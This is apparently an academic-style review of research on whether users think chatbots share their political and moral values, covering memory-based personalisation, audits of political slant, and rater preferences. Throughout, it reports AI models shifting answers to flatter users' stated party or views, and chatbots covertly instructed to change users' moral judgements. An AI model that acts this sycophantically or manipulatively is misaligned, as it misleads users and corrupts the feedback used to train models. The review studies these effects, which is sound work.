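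These results suggest that most people had not already assumed that ChatGPT was against them. If they had, the warning should have had little effect. By the same reasoning, Republicans should have reacted less than Democrats, because they more often saw a bias against their party even without a warning. They did react less, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

However, the results do not show that people had assumed the chatbot agreed with them. Suppose Maria, who leans left, reads a warning that ChatGPT leans right. She will trust it less, and so find it less persuasive, whether she had thought it shared her politics, thought it was neutral, or never considered the question.

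To test whether people assume that ChatGPT is neutral or that it favours their own party, researchers could add a group who read that it favours their party. If people already assume this, the message should make little difference. If they assume that ChatGPT is neutral, the message might make it more persuasive, although some people might distrust a biased source even when the bias suits them. DiGiuseppe and Robison did not include such a group.

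Most people who were given no warning had no strong opinion when asked directly about ChatGPT's bias, but this question does not establish how many thought it was on their side. The published figure is the share who saw a bias against their own party, excluding people who answered "don't know". It does not separate those who thought ChatGPT favoured their side from those who thought it was neutral. Three rounds of disagreement before the question could also have removed an earlier impression that ChatGPT was on their side.

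The simplest explanation is that most people had not assigned ChatGPT a political side and gave it the benefit of the doubt. The warnings would then have worked even if nobody had projected their politics onto it. This may also explain why a warning reduced ChatGPT's influence, whereas noticing a bias had no clear effect in the experiment by Fisher and colleagues. The warning told people that the bias was against them, while some of those who noticed a bias themselves may have been happy with its direction.

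## What people believe about a chatbot's moral values

Most people may not think of ChatGPT as having a political side, but many have ideas about how a machine handles right and wrong. Some of these ideas are about the user ("it knows what matters to me") and some are about machines in general ("it only counts lives"). The two kinds of idea can lead a user to opposite guesses about the values a chatbot will express.

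Suppose Maria puts loyalty to her family above equal treatment of strangers. After months of conversations with a chatbot, she might believe that it understands this priority, that it can imitate it, or that it shares it. The chatbot could describe her priority accurately and even write a job recommendation for her cousin that she would sign. But if a stranger asked it whether to hire a cousin or a better-qualified applicant, it might always recommend the better-qualified applicant. In that case, Maria would be wrong to believe that the chatbot shares her priority, and only this belief counts as perceived alignment.

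People seem to distinguish between whether an AI system understands what matters to them and whether its actions reflect it. In *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire by having 607 people rate AI systems across six scenarios, and the answers fell into these two groups. A user could give an obedient assistant full marks on both without thinking that it had any priorities of its own.

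### A month of messages

*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) examined understanding and imitation in more depth. Twenty people in their twenties texted a chatbot called Day for about a month, sending an average of 159 messages each. Day ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Its instructions told it to chat like a good friend and did not mention values. Participants also filled in a standard 57-item questionnaire that scores people on 19 values, such as achievement, tradition and care for nature.

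In long interviews, the participants then judged how well an AI had done three tasks:

- **Extracting their values.** The AI turned each person's messages into a map of topics, linked to areas of life such as work and family. Eighteen of the 20 agreed that the map was accurate.
- **Acting them out.** Participants read four unlabelled answers to each of five questions, three of which they had written themselves, such as "What does love mean to you?" The AI based one answer on their messages, one on their questionnaire scores, one on random values and one on the opposite of their values. For the questions they had written, the average ratings were 4.83, 4.62, 3.70 and 2.27, respectively, where 6 meant "very much like me".
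- **Explaining them.** The AI filled in the 57-item questionnaire as it thought the participant would, with a reason for each answer. Participants compared the resulting chart of values with their own, without knowing which was which, and then read the reasons.

The last task allows a comparison with independently measured values. The AI's answer matched the participant's 30% of the time and was within one point on the six-point scale 64% of the time. Two people answering at random would be within one point of each other 44% of the time, and people's real answers tend to cluster, which makes close answers even more likely. For the value of developing one's own ideas, the AI was within one point 75% of the time but scored only 0.01 on a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Nearly everyone may endorse that value, so the AI could come close without any information about the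 individual. It scored higher on humility (0.48) and achievement (0.41).

Fifteen of the 20 participants thought the chart from their own questionnaire represented them better, and five preferred the AI's. After the study, 13 agreed that AI can understand human values, and seven agreed that it can have them. These questions were about AI in general, so they don't show whether anyone thought Day shared their values. In the three tasks, the AI described or spoke for the participant, and none of the tasks showed what Day would favour when speaking for itself.

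Vague moral answers, like the sketchy descriptions that Ross and colleagues discussed, leave readers room to fill in their own views, so users could see more agreement than there is. The answers based on random values scored slightly above the middle of the scale, and some participants found them general enough to fit almost any values. One man gave the top score both to an answer in his own voice and to its opposite, because he didn't think they contradicted each other.

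The AI's explanations could also change how participants saw themselves. The same man had rated the importance of his country's security to him as 5 out of 6. The AI guessed 2 because he had never mentioned it. After reading this explanation, he decided the AI was right. He may have been more impressed by its understanding afterward, even though it had failed to predict his answer.

Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a chatbot uses its apparent understanding of people to steer them or get information from them. A chatbot can reflect a user's values perfectly and still work against the user's interests. For example, a sales chatbot that had learned how much Maria cares about her family could present an expensive insurance policy as a duty to her children. The warning is based partly on worst-case scenarios raised in the interviews. Day had no hidden aim, so the study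 did not test whether this tactic works.

To reduce the risk, Yun and colleagues suggest that chatbots keep emotional support separate from suggestions and let users see the reasoning behind an answer. Since a smooth explanation can be too persuasive, they also want a chatbot to show its uncertainty, the messages it relied on and the case against its conclusion.

### Whether a match in values changes what people do

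Two Chinese experiments tested whether people rely more on an adviser whose values seem to match theirs. In the first, from *Differences in Value Alignment Effects Between Human-AI Interaction and Interpersonal Interaction* (Li and Xu, 2025), 145 young adults read statements about social issues from two advisers, one conservative and one open to change. Half read that both advisers were AIs, and the other half that both were people. Participants rated how similar each adviser's views were to their own and picked the more similar one, which counted as the match.

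Participants then imagined dilemmas in finance, healthcare and hiring. They were more willing to seek and follow the similar adviser's advice. The effect was large and did not differ significantly between AI and human advisers.

In the second experiment, 116 people completed a values questionnaire and saw charts comparing their values with those of two advisers. This time the researchers set the match themselves: on the charts, they drew one adviser's values close to the participant's and the other's further away. A closer match again made people more willing to seek and follow advice. It mattered about equally for AI and human advisers on questions of fact, but less for AI advisers on questions of value. The evidence for this difference was clearer for following advice than for seeking it, where the overall test narrowly missed statistical significance.

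Li and Xu suggest that questions of value remind people that an AI has no genuine values, and they worry that people are less vigilant about an AI's values than about a person's. But someone who doubts that a machine can hold values has some reason to ignore a chart of them. The advisers were also imaginary, so there were no real answers to misjudge. The researchers excluded people who picked the wrong adviser as the more similar one, though only four people in the second experiment gave invalid answers of any kind.

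People's opinion of an adviser may be a poor guide to how much it influences them. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026), participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than a language model, but the model's advice on everyday moral dilemmas changed their judgements just as much. In a second study, participants first interacted with a real language model that gave either good or irrelevant advice. Which kind they received made no difference to how persuasive they found the model afterwards.

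### The expectation that machines count outcomes

People expect different moral advice from a machine than from a person, so they don't simply assume that everyone shares their morals. Across two studies in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2025) asked about 2,000 people in Britain to judge moral dilemmas, such as whether to smother a crying baby so that enemy soldiers don't find a group of people in hiding. Participants gave their own judgement, then read advice attributed to an AI or a human expert. The advice either put the best overall outcome first (the utilitarian position) or appealed to a duty, such as the duty not to kill. The researchers wrote the advice and gave both kinds of adviser the same reasons.

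In the second study, participants also rated how much the advice surprised them. Their ratings implied that they expected more utilitarian advice from an AI than from a human. In both studies, people who agreed with an AI's advice expected to agree with their adviser less on future problems than people who agreed with a human's advice.

Studies in which people explain their views have similar findings. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of ethical decisions in the military, one participant said of a robot adviser, "He only sees the end goal." Some participants distrusted its moral reasoning even when its advice matched their own thinking. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), people discussed moral dilemmas with an AI model. One participant described the model as "simply a soulless machine" that calculates how many people to save. Another recalled that it had called a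 dilemma ambiguous, which a machine that only counted lives would be unlikely to do.

People may also think that an AI lacks human motives, good and bad. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reports that people were more accepting of AI that checks whether others follow moral rules than of AI that makes moral decisions. Among those asked about checking, 35% mentioned that AI has no ulterior motives. Among those asked about decisions, 52% said that moral situations need humans because such situations are emotional, subjective or complex.

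These findings rule out the simplest form of projection, in which people treat a chatbot as a copy of themselves. They do not rule out a weaker form. Let *u* run from −3 (firmly against sacrificing one person to save several) to +3 (firmly for it), and suppose that people predict a chatbot's position as

*p* = 1 + 0.3*u*.

The 1 represents a shared belief that machines favour sacrifice, and the 0.3 represents self-projection. Both numbers are illustrative. If Maria is at −2 and Paul is at +2, she places the chatbot at +0.4 (1 − 0.6) and he places it at +1.6 (1 + 0.6). Both think it gives more weight to outcomes than a neutral adviser would, but each guess leans towards that person's own view.

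Myers and Everett's data might show whether people project their own moral judgements onto AI. If they do, those who favour the sacrifice themselves should be less surprised when an AI recommends it. The published analysis of surprise included the advice, the adviser and the type of dilemma, but not participants' own judgements. The data are public, so other researchers could check. For now, people's lower expected agreement with AI could reflect either weaker projection onto machines or a stereotype about them. In He and colleagues' experiments on economic choices, where people's predictions included generosity, they projected themselves onto a chatbot only slightly less than onto other people.

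The stereotype may be mostly wrong. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) put two dilemmas to eight models. In one, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several, and seven models would pull it. In the other, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a person in front of it. Only Google's Gemini would do so, while six models refused and one declined to answer. Most people make the same distinction, even though the death tolls are the same. Both dilemmas are famous, so models may have learned the usual answers to them without applying the same distinction elsewhere.

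If a chatbot refuses to push (*m* = −2), Maria agrees with it exactly but doesn't know it. Paul, who would push, wrongly thinks it nearly agrees with him. Both mistakes come from the same belief about machines.

On many moral questions, a user might do better to expect a chatbot to answer as people generally do. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), which is sceptical of using models in place of human participants, cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios from earlier psychological studies correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings. This means the model and people ranked the scenarios in nearly the same order, though one could still have rated them more harshly. The correlation is also little evidence of how closely the model agrees with any one user, whose views may be far from the average.

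### Moral judgements without a label

People seem to like a chatbot's moral reasoning better when they aren't thinking of a machine. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages about why an act, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, was or was not wrong. Each pair had one passage by GPT-4 and one by a university student. The researchers had picked the best passages from 68 students. The researchers did not mention AI at first, and only seven participants guessed that a machine had written any of the passages.

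Participants agreed with GPT-4's passages more often than with the students'. They also rated GPT-4's passages as more intelligent, fair, trustworthy and virtuous, but not reliably more or less compassionate. The researchers then revealed that a computer had written one passage in each pair and asked participants to identify it. About 80% of participants were right more than half the time. Many mentioned word choice and length as clues, and 68% said at least once that the computer's passage was more rational or less emotional.

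Participants rated their willingness to consult an AI for moral advice at an average of 2.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. But they did not rate the passages again after learning that AI had written some of them, so the experiment cannot show whether knowing this changed their opinion of the same text. Their agreement with GPT-4 also does not show that they shared its values, since two people can both condemn a robbery and prefer one explanation because it is better written.

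*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* also describes a 2025 follow-up that found a similar result with a newer model and stronger human comparisons. Participants rated GPT-4o's moral reasoning as slightly more moral, trustworthy and correct than that of a representative sample of Americans and that of an expert ethicist.

The style of an answer also affects the moral qualities people see in a chatbot. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, participants thought a warm chatbot was more capable of moral emotions when the stakes were low. When the stakes were high, they saw more moral capacity in a competent-sounding one, especially if it recommended accepting harm to one person to save others. Users may therefore disagree about a chatbot's values because they have seen it in different situations, rather than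 because they projected their own differing values onto it.

### Three measurements that no study has combined

No study of moral values appears to have measured all three of these on the same questions: a person's own view, the view they attribute to the chatbot, and the chatbot's actual answers.

| Study | Person's own view | View attributed to the AI | AI's actual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | Values questionnaire | Not measured | Only answers given on the participant's behalf |
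| Li and Xu, second experiment | Values questionnaire | Similarity to the participant, after seeing a chart | None; the researchers drew the charts |
| Myers and Everett | Judgement of each dilemma | Surprise and expected future agreement | None; the researchers wrote the advice |
| Aharoni and colleagues | Not measured separately | Agreement with unlabelled passages | Ten passages by GPT-4 |

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) also comes close to this question. It set language models to favour either duties or outcomes and measured participants' own moral inclinations, but its aim was to find out how far the models changed people, rather than what people thought the models' values were.

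The research still lacks a test in which participants predict a particular chatbot's answer before seeing it, and researchers check those predictions by asking that chatbot the same question many times. The questions would also have to force a choice between values. Almost everyone approves of both loyalty and fairness, and a chatbot will probably endorse both, so a user who says that it shares these values is likely to be right. Maria's mistake would show up only if someone asked the chatbot to choose between the cousin and the better-qualified applicant.

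## Agreement that is real because the chatbot or the user has moved

If ChatGPT has adapted its answers to Maria's earlier conversations, she may be right that the version she uses agrees with her, but wrong when she tells Paul that ChatGPT in general favours a higher minimum wage. How wrong she is depends on how much its answers to her have changed.

Let *m*₀ be the average position of the model's answers to someone it has no information about. Let κ be the share of the distance between *m*₀ and the user's position that personalisation covers. The answers in a user's own account are then at

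*m* = *m*₀ + κ(*u* − *m*₀).

If *m*₀ is 0 and κ is 0.5, Maria, at +2, gets answers at +1, and Paul, at −2, gets answers at −1. Both can report exactly what they read and still disagree about where ChatGPT stands. If users also project, giving their own position a weight of ρ, their reports differ by

ρ + (1 − ρ)κ

for each point of difference between their own positions. Even with no projection, a κ of 0.5 would produce a slope of 0.5, slightly steeper than any in He and colleagues' experiment. That experiment involved no personalisation, but studies of people's own chatbots do, so the size of κ matters.

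### ChatGPT with its memory on and off

CITP, the technology policy center at Princeton University, audited ChatGPT in users' own accounts in the last days before the November 2026 midterms. It recruited 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races. Participants described their politics to the researchers, then installed a browser extension that put election questions to ChatGPT. Some questions were about the effects of tariffs or the candidates' positions, and others were about who to vote for. The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated every answer from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans), with no indication of which answers had used memory.

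ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, so answers with memory on and off would differ a little even if memory had no effect. The researchers therefore subtracted the usual difference between two answers with memory off, which left an effect of 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party.

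This shift is very small, about 0.08 points, so a Democrat and a Republican who asked the same question would get answers less than 0.2 points apart on a scale that spans six points. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random answer with memory on would be friendlier to the user's party than one with memory off about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if memory had no effect. For partisans two points from neutral, κ would be about 0.04. Maria placed a neutral answer on the minimum wage at +1. A shift of this size would have moved that answer to about +0.1, which is 0.9 points short of her guess.

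Some answers moved much further. When a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy asked who to vote for, the answer scored 0 with memory off. With memory on, it scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about prescription drug costs got an answer that scored −1.5 with memory off and 0 with memory on. That answer moved towards the user's party but only to neutral, so the user would have been wrong to take it as agreement. Since the average shift was so small, most answers must have moved very little, or some must have moved the other way.

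The AI judges found only two outright recommendations among 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Both came with memory on, but even if memory made no difference, that would happen by chance about one time in four. The researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone, so the shift seems to have come from what the answers emphasised. A user who sees only one version of an answer would find a difference in emphasis hard to notice.

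CITP calls these results preliminary and warns that the numbers may change. The AI judges may also rate slant differently from ordinary readers. The audit may understate personalisation overall, because chatbots often have access to a user's name and approximate location even with memory off. The researchers also chose the questions, while people's own wording can reveal their politics. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that ten models changed their positions on political topics in response to the terms and assumptions in a question. If Maria asks how much a higher minimum wage would help workers and Paul asks how many jobs it would destroy, they may get different answers even from new accounts.

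The effect of memory probably varies a lot between users. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tried to get an earlier version of ChatGPT to save political opinions in its memory. It saved a view on abortion only after eight messages on the subject, and it saved nothing about gun rights after eleven messages in favour of them.

A chatbot also needs to work out a user's politics from what it has stored. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students at American colleges use a chatbot for two weeks, then rate political explanations that two models had written with and without access to those conversations. Access brought the explanations closer to a student's views, by 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale, but only if the model could infer those views accurately. The students judged that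 GPT-4.1 Mini understood their politics at least somewhat accurately in 71% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 45%. However, they rated both the models' understanding and the explanations' closeness to their views, so a student who readily feels understood might give high marks for both.

### What happens when users say who they are

Chatbots' answers shift much more when a user states a political identity. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Petter Törnberg and Michelle Schimmel of the University of Amsterdam put 1,540 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys to six models in April 2026 and compared their answers with those of Democrats and Republicans. When the questions had no introduction, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 57% to 63% of them.

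The researchers added one sentence to the 500 questions that divided the parties most: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." Another version described the asker as a progressive Democrat. On the 30 most partisan questions, they also had the models report which answer the asker wanted to hear.

| Introduction | Questions on which models were closer to Democrats (%) | Reports that the asker wanted the Democratic answer (%) |
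|---|---|---|
| None | 70–77 | 75 |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93 | 87 |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43 | 19 |

All six models moved from the Democratic side to the Republican side when the asker was a conservative. This shift, measured by the distance between the models' answers and each party's, was about eight times as large as the shift when the asker was a progressive.

One reason is that a model that already sides with Democrats on three-quarters of the questions has little room to move further left. The models that leaned furthest left by default also tended to move furthest right for a conservative, which fits this explanation, though there were only six models. Törnberg and Schimmel also suggest that the models treat an unidentified asker as someone who wants a left-leaning answer. When the models were asked to describe the likely asker, 94% of the replies named a researcher,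 a pollster or an academic. The researchers acknowledge that such replies may not reveal what produced the models' answers.

Because of this asymmetry, conservatives could misjudge the default model more than progressives do. Suppose the answers of a model near the middle of these ranges match the Democratic position on 74% of the questions by default, on 89% when Maria introduces herself as a progressive, and on 29% when Paul introduces himself as a conservative. If Maria and Paul read their own answers correctly but assume everyone gets the same ones, Maria overestimates how often the model's default answers match her party's position by 15 percentage points (89% instead of 74%), and Paul overestimates how often they match his party's by 45 points (71% instead of 26%). This may also partly explain why Republicans trust chatbots about as much as Democrats do, even though they see more left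 slant in answers that weren't tailored to any user.

The effect is likely to be smaller in ordinary use, since few people announce their party before asking a question. The models also had to pick one of the listed answers, whereas ChatGPT can give both sides in a long reply. The introduction could also work as a request to answer like a conservative Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel think this probably contributes to the shift but doubt that it explains all of it. Still, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu found a similar asymmetry when they entered opinions in ChatGPT's settings without naming a party. With Democratic opinions in the settings, ChatGPT's answers were closest to those from a blank account. Their study was small, with three accounts and eight questions.

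### The same belief can be true of one chatbot and false of another

Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, let political identity come out more naturally. In 7,500 scripted conversations with systems from six companies, the user revealed a political identity through small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, four of the systems treated users in quite different ways:

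| System | What it did on abortion | Who would be right to think it agreed with them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT | Took the side of every user | Liberals and conservatives, each about their own chatbot |
| xAI's Grok | Took conservatives' side and gave liberals centrist answers | Conservatives |
| Anthropic's Claude | Answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time, without taking their side, and almost nobody else | Nobody, as a rule |
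| Google's Gemma | Declined to take a position with anyone | Nobody |

The systems' agreement with users also depended on the topic. Five of the six kept the same position on climate change and Nazism with every user, but all six went along with the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza. People who chat mostly about trivial matters could therefore find that a chatbot always agrees with them, and wrongly expect it to agree about abortion or climate change too.

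Software updates can also make a user's correct belief about a chatbot's views false. Grok 3 accommodated both liberals and conservatives on abortion, but Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives. A liberal who had correctly concluded that Grok 3 agreed with her on abortion would have needed to check again after the update.

A chatbot can move towards the typical view of a user's party and away from the user's own view. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes how models react to a stated opinion from how they react to a label such as "Republican". With only a label, the model has to infer the opinion from a stereotype. A Republican who opposes the death penalty but mentions only her party might therefore get an answer that favours it. In an average for each party, like the one in the Princeton audit, this would appear as a shift towards the user.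 If she also projects her own view onto the answer, she may not notice that the answer has moved away from it.

### How often Claude repeated users' values

Most conversations with chatbots are not about politics. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) looked for values of any kind in 308,210 conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in February 2025, selected because they called for judgement and not just facts. Claude models labelled the values that users stated and those that Claude's responses showed, such as authenticity or harm prevention.

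Claude supported the user's values in 42.7% of these conversations and resisted them in 5.4%. In many of the others, the user expressed no clear values. Claude was supportive in about two-thirds of all the conversations in which the user did express clear values. But support often meant helping the user act on a value without expressing the same one. Claude and the user expressed the same value in 20.1% of supportive conversations, 15.3% of those in which Claude steered the user towards another perspective, and 1.2% of those in which it strongly resisted.

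These figures are weak evidence that Claude adopts its users' values. Some matches would occur by coincidence. Claude's responses showed "clarity" in 16.6% of all conversations, so a user who asked for clarity would sometimes get it anyway. Other matches were probably about the task. Users mentioned authenticity more than any other value, most often when they wanted help with marketing material, fiction or career documents. A user who asks for a cover letter that sounds authentic and gets one learns very little about Claude's moral priorities.

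The labels also don't show who expressed a value first. Huang and colleagues often assume that Claude's values depend on the user's, since the user opens the conversation. But a user can also pick up a value from Claude and repeat it several messages later.

### When the user moves

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive*, tested whether people pick up policy opinions in this way. They asked 1,500 respondents about four policy proposals each. For each proposal, they randomly decided whether the respondent would get a chat box, and those who did had to spend at least three minutes on the question. The chat box connected to a language model that had given extreme answers to survey questions on the topic. Researchers had not told these models which side to take, unlike the models in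 the experiments with covertly biased chatbots.

Respondents who used a chatbot were 5 percentage points more likely to give the same answer as the model. The effect was 7 points on immigration and 8 on the police. The researchers did not show respondents the model's answer, and only 3.5% of respondents' messages asked for its position, while two-thirds asked for information. People can therefore come to share a chatbot's view without knowing what it is. Those who followed politics closely were no less affected.

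With an effect of 5 points, most people who agreed with a model afterwards would probably have agreed with it anyway. The experiment compared answers from people with and without a chatbot, not the same person's answers before and after. People with a chatbot typically spent 225 seconds on a question, compared with 16 seconds for those without one, so some of the effect may have come from thinking longer.

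Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, did measure people's views beforehand. In Hong Kong, 53 young adults rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. In one case, a manager promoted a relative who performed poorly, much like Maria's dilemma about her cousin. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their judgement, and four with a neutral chatbot. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency on acts the participant had rated above 5, and for a stricter view on acts rated below 5.

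Participants' ratings moved in both directions. Among the 47 who came back two weeks later, ratings of the acts for which the chatbot had urged leniency fell from 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the conversation, and were 6.81 at the follow-up. For the 26 who had also discussed acts that they rated below 5, ratings of those acts rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then 4.67. Ratings of the acts they discussed with the neutral chatbot hardly changed. The effect appears to have lasted, but the extra movement during the two weeks could easily be due to chance.

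The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, but extreme ratings tend to drift that way whenever people repeat them, so this drift could explain the change. The stable ratings in the neutral conversations don't rule that out, because they started near the middle, at about 5.5. Teng and colleagues report that further checks did rule it out, but the sample is small.

Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likable and convincing, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that participants were unaware of the influence. This evidence is indirect, because people can notice an attempt to persuade them and still like the persuader. Participants who ended up closer to the chatbot's position would also have been wrong to think they had discovered its values, because with the same instructions it argued for leniency or strictness depending on what the participant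 had said first.

### Why agreement after use does not show who moved

Suppose that after a year of conversations, Maria is at +1 on the minimum wage and so are the answers she gets. At least four histories could have led there:

| What happened | Maria before | Model's default | Maria after | Answers she gets afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moved | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| The chatbot moved | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
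| Maria moved | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Both moved | +2 | 0 | +1 | +1 |

If Maria says that her chatbot agrees with her, she is right in all four cases. But if the chatbot alone changed position, she would be wrong to think that the model generally favours a higher minimum wage, because its default position is against one. If Maria alone changed position, she would be right about the default but wrong to treat the chatbot's agreement as independent support for her opinion, because she got that opinion from the chatbot.

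A survey at the end of the year could not distinguish these histories. Researchers would need to know Maria's views before she started using the chatbot and how the model answered users without information about them. They can often estimate those default answers later by turning memory off or opening a new account, provided the company still offers the same version. But they can't recover Maria's earlier views unless someone recorded them.

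The Princeton researchers asked participants about their politics when many had presumably been using ChatGPT for some time. Their comparison shows that memory moved answers towards the party participants supported at that point, but not whether earlier conversations had influenced the opinions stored in that memory. A few chats are unlikely to have changed anyone's party, but they could have changed someone's opinion about tariffs. Researchers could reduce this problem by studying people who have never used a chatbot, or an issue so new that nobody has discussed it with one.

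## How misjudged agreement can distort human feedback

If Maria misjudges whether her own chatbot shares her values, the mistake mostly affects her, but if she is a rater, a company may train its next model on her mistaken judgment. Such mistakes could distort feedback in at least four ways. Raters may reward an answer for agreeing with them, read their own view into a vague answer, give their own opinion when a company asks what most users would want, or check an answer less carefully because they assume the chatbot shares their values. Most of the evidence comes from people who were not raters, so the effect on reward models is largely inferred.

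### Rewarding agreement

Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, had a representative sample of 1,000 people in the UK discuss a proposal for a few minutes with an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-5. The proposals included higher taxes for the rich and the use of animals in research. The researchers first measured participants' opinions, then randomly assigned the assistant to argue for or against the proposal and to be extroverted or introverted.

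Participants rated assistants that shared their opinion as more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive, and were more satisfied with them. The more a participant favoured the proposal, the more they trusted the assistant that argued for it (a correlation of 0.29) and the less they trusted the one that argued against it (−0.24). Squaring these correlations shows that opinions accounted for 6% to 8% of the variation in trust, compared with 2% to 5% for satisfaction. Agreement therefore affected the ratings, but other factors explained most of the variation.

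The agreement in this experiment was real. In 50 simulated conversations, another AI model identified the assistant's side correctly every time. So we have to infer that people also reward agreement they only imagine. Kim and colleagues' experiment gives this some support, because people who missed a chatbot's disagreement seem to have enjoyed the conversation more.

Participants' ratings were a poor guide to the assistants' influence. They rated assistants that agreed with them as more persuasive, but their opinions changed more after talking to assistants that disagreed. People who already agree have less reason to change their minds, and extreme answers tend to move towards the middle anyway, so disagreement may have less effect than these results suggest. Still, a developer who used these ratings to find the most influential assistant would have picked the wrong one.

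Agreement can also make a chatbot look unbiased. Rathje, Ye and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 people for *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025). In the first, according to Hedrih's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (2026), participants talked about gun control with a chatbot that validated their view, one that questioned it or one with no special instructions, while a control group talked about cats and dogs. Later experiments added abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

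*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that a validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. A questioning chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme, and a chatbot without instructions had no significant effect on extremity. People preferred the validating chatbots and saw them as unbiased, but saw the questioning ones as highly biased. The third experiment separated facts from validation and found that one-sided facts made attitudes more extreme, while validation made the conversation enjoyable.

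The result on bias is evidence of where people put the neutral point. If a chatbot takes exactly Maria's position, projection can't change where she places it, and the slant she reports is (1 − λ)*u*, where λ is again how far her neutral point moves towards her own view. She will report no slant only if λ is 1, meaning she treats her own opinion as neutral. People can't generally judge political answers this way, since Democrats said that most companies' models leaned towards their own party. Perhaps the difference arose because these participants discussed their own views with the chatbot, and facts that support what a person already thinks may not look like bias.

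### Accuracy and approval

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. Naveed and Fain told an "objective" version to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, gave two others mild and strong instructions to be sycophantic, and gave a baseline version no such instructions. They measured how often each version still gave the right answer after a user repeatedly argued for a wrong one. Separately, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version and rated it on five-point scales.

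| Version | Correct after pressure (%) | Respect, compared with the objective version | Satisfaction, compared with the objective version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9 | – | – |
| Baseline | 59.6 | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7 | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7 | +0.81 | +0.52 |

Participants rated the most accurate version lowest, but they did not see the accuracy test, so they were not choosing wrong answers over right ones. The instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, and people may have disliked the tone. Changes in confidence may also have affected the ratings, since participants became less confident in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% with the baseline.

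The two sycophantic versions did no better than the baseline. In one test where 50% would be neutral, the baseline already took the user's side on 71.7% of questions, so there may have been little approval left to gain. Constant agreement may also make a chatbot less credible, as several comments suggested in *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), where ten participants criticised the arguments of an overly agreeable chatbot. But some people took its agreement as real support for their ideas, especially when its tone was neutral.

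People also like agreement when they ask about their private lives. Iyer describes two experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which 1,604 people read or took part in conversations about personal conflicts. The participants rated sycophantic answers as better and more trustworthy, and became more convinced that they were in the right.

Westwood and colleagues found that Republicans, Democrats and independents all rated unslanted political answers highest. This finding and the results above can both be true, despite their apparent conflict. Eder and colleagues' assistants always took a side, so the study could not show whether participants would have liked a neutral one even more. People can prefer an assistant that agrees with them to one that opposes them and still like a neutral one best. Naveed and Fain's results fit this explanation, since opposing users lowered an assistant's approval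 but extra flattery did not raise it. The settings also differed, because Westwood and colleagues' respondents read answers to a fixed set of questions and nobody had contradicted them.

### What raters have actually chosen

The best evidence about raters comes from the choices that developers and researchers collect. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets of these choices. Anthropic's HH-RLHF contains choices by crowdworkers who imagined they had written the requests. Chatbot Arena contains votes by members of the public on answers to their own questions. Community Alignment contains choices by paid raters in five countries. An AI grader scored how far each answer went along with the claims in the user's message.

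| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable (%) | Equally agreeable (%) | Less agreeable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5 | 39.6 | 24.9 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4 | 51.8 | 19.8 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8 | 69.8 | 14.3 |

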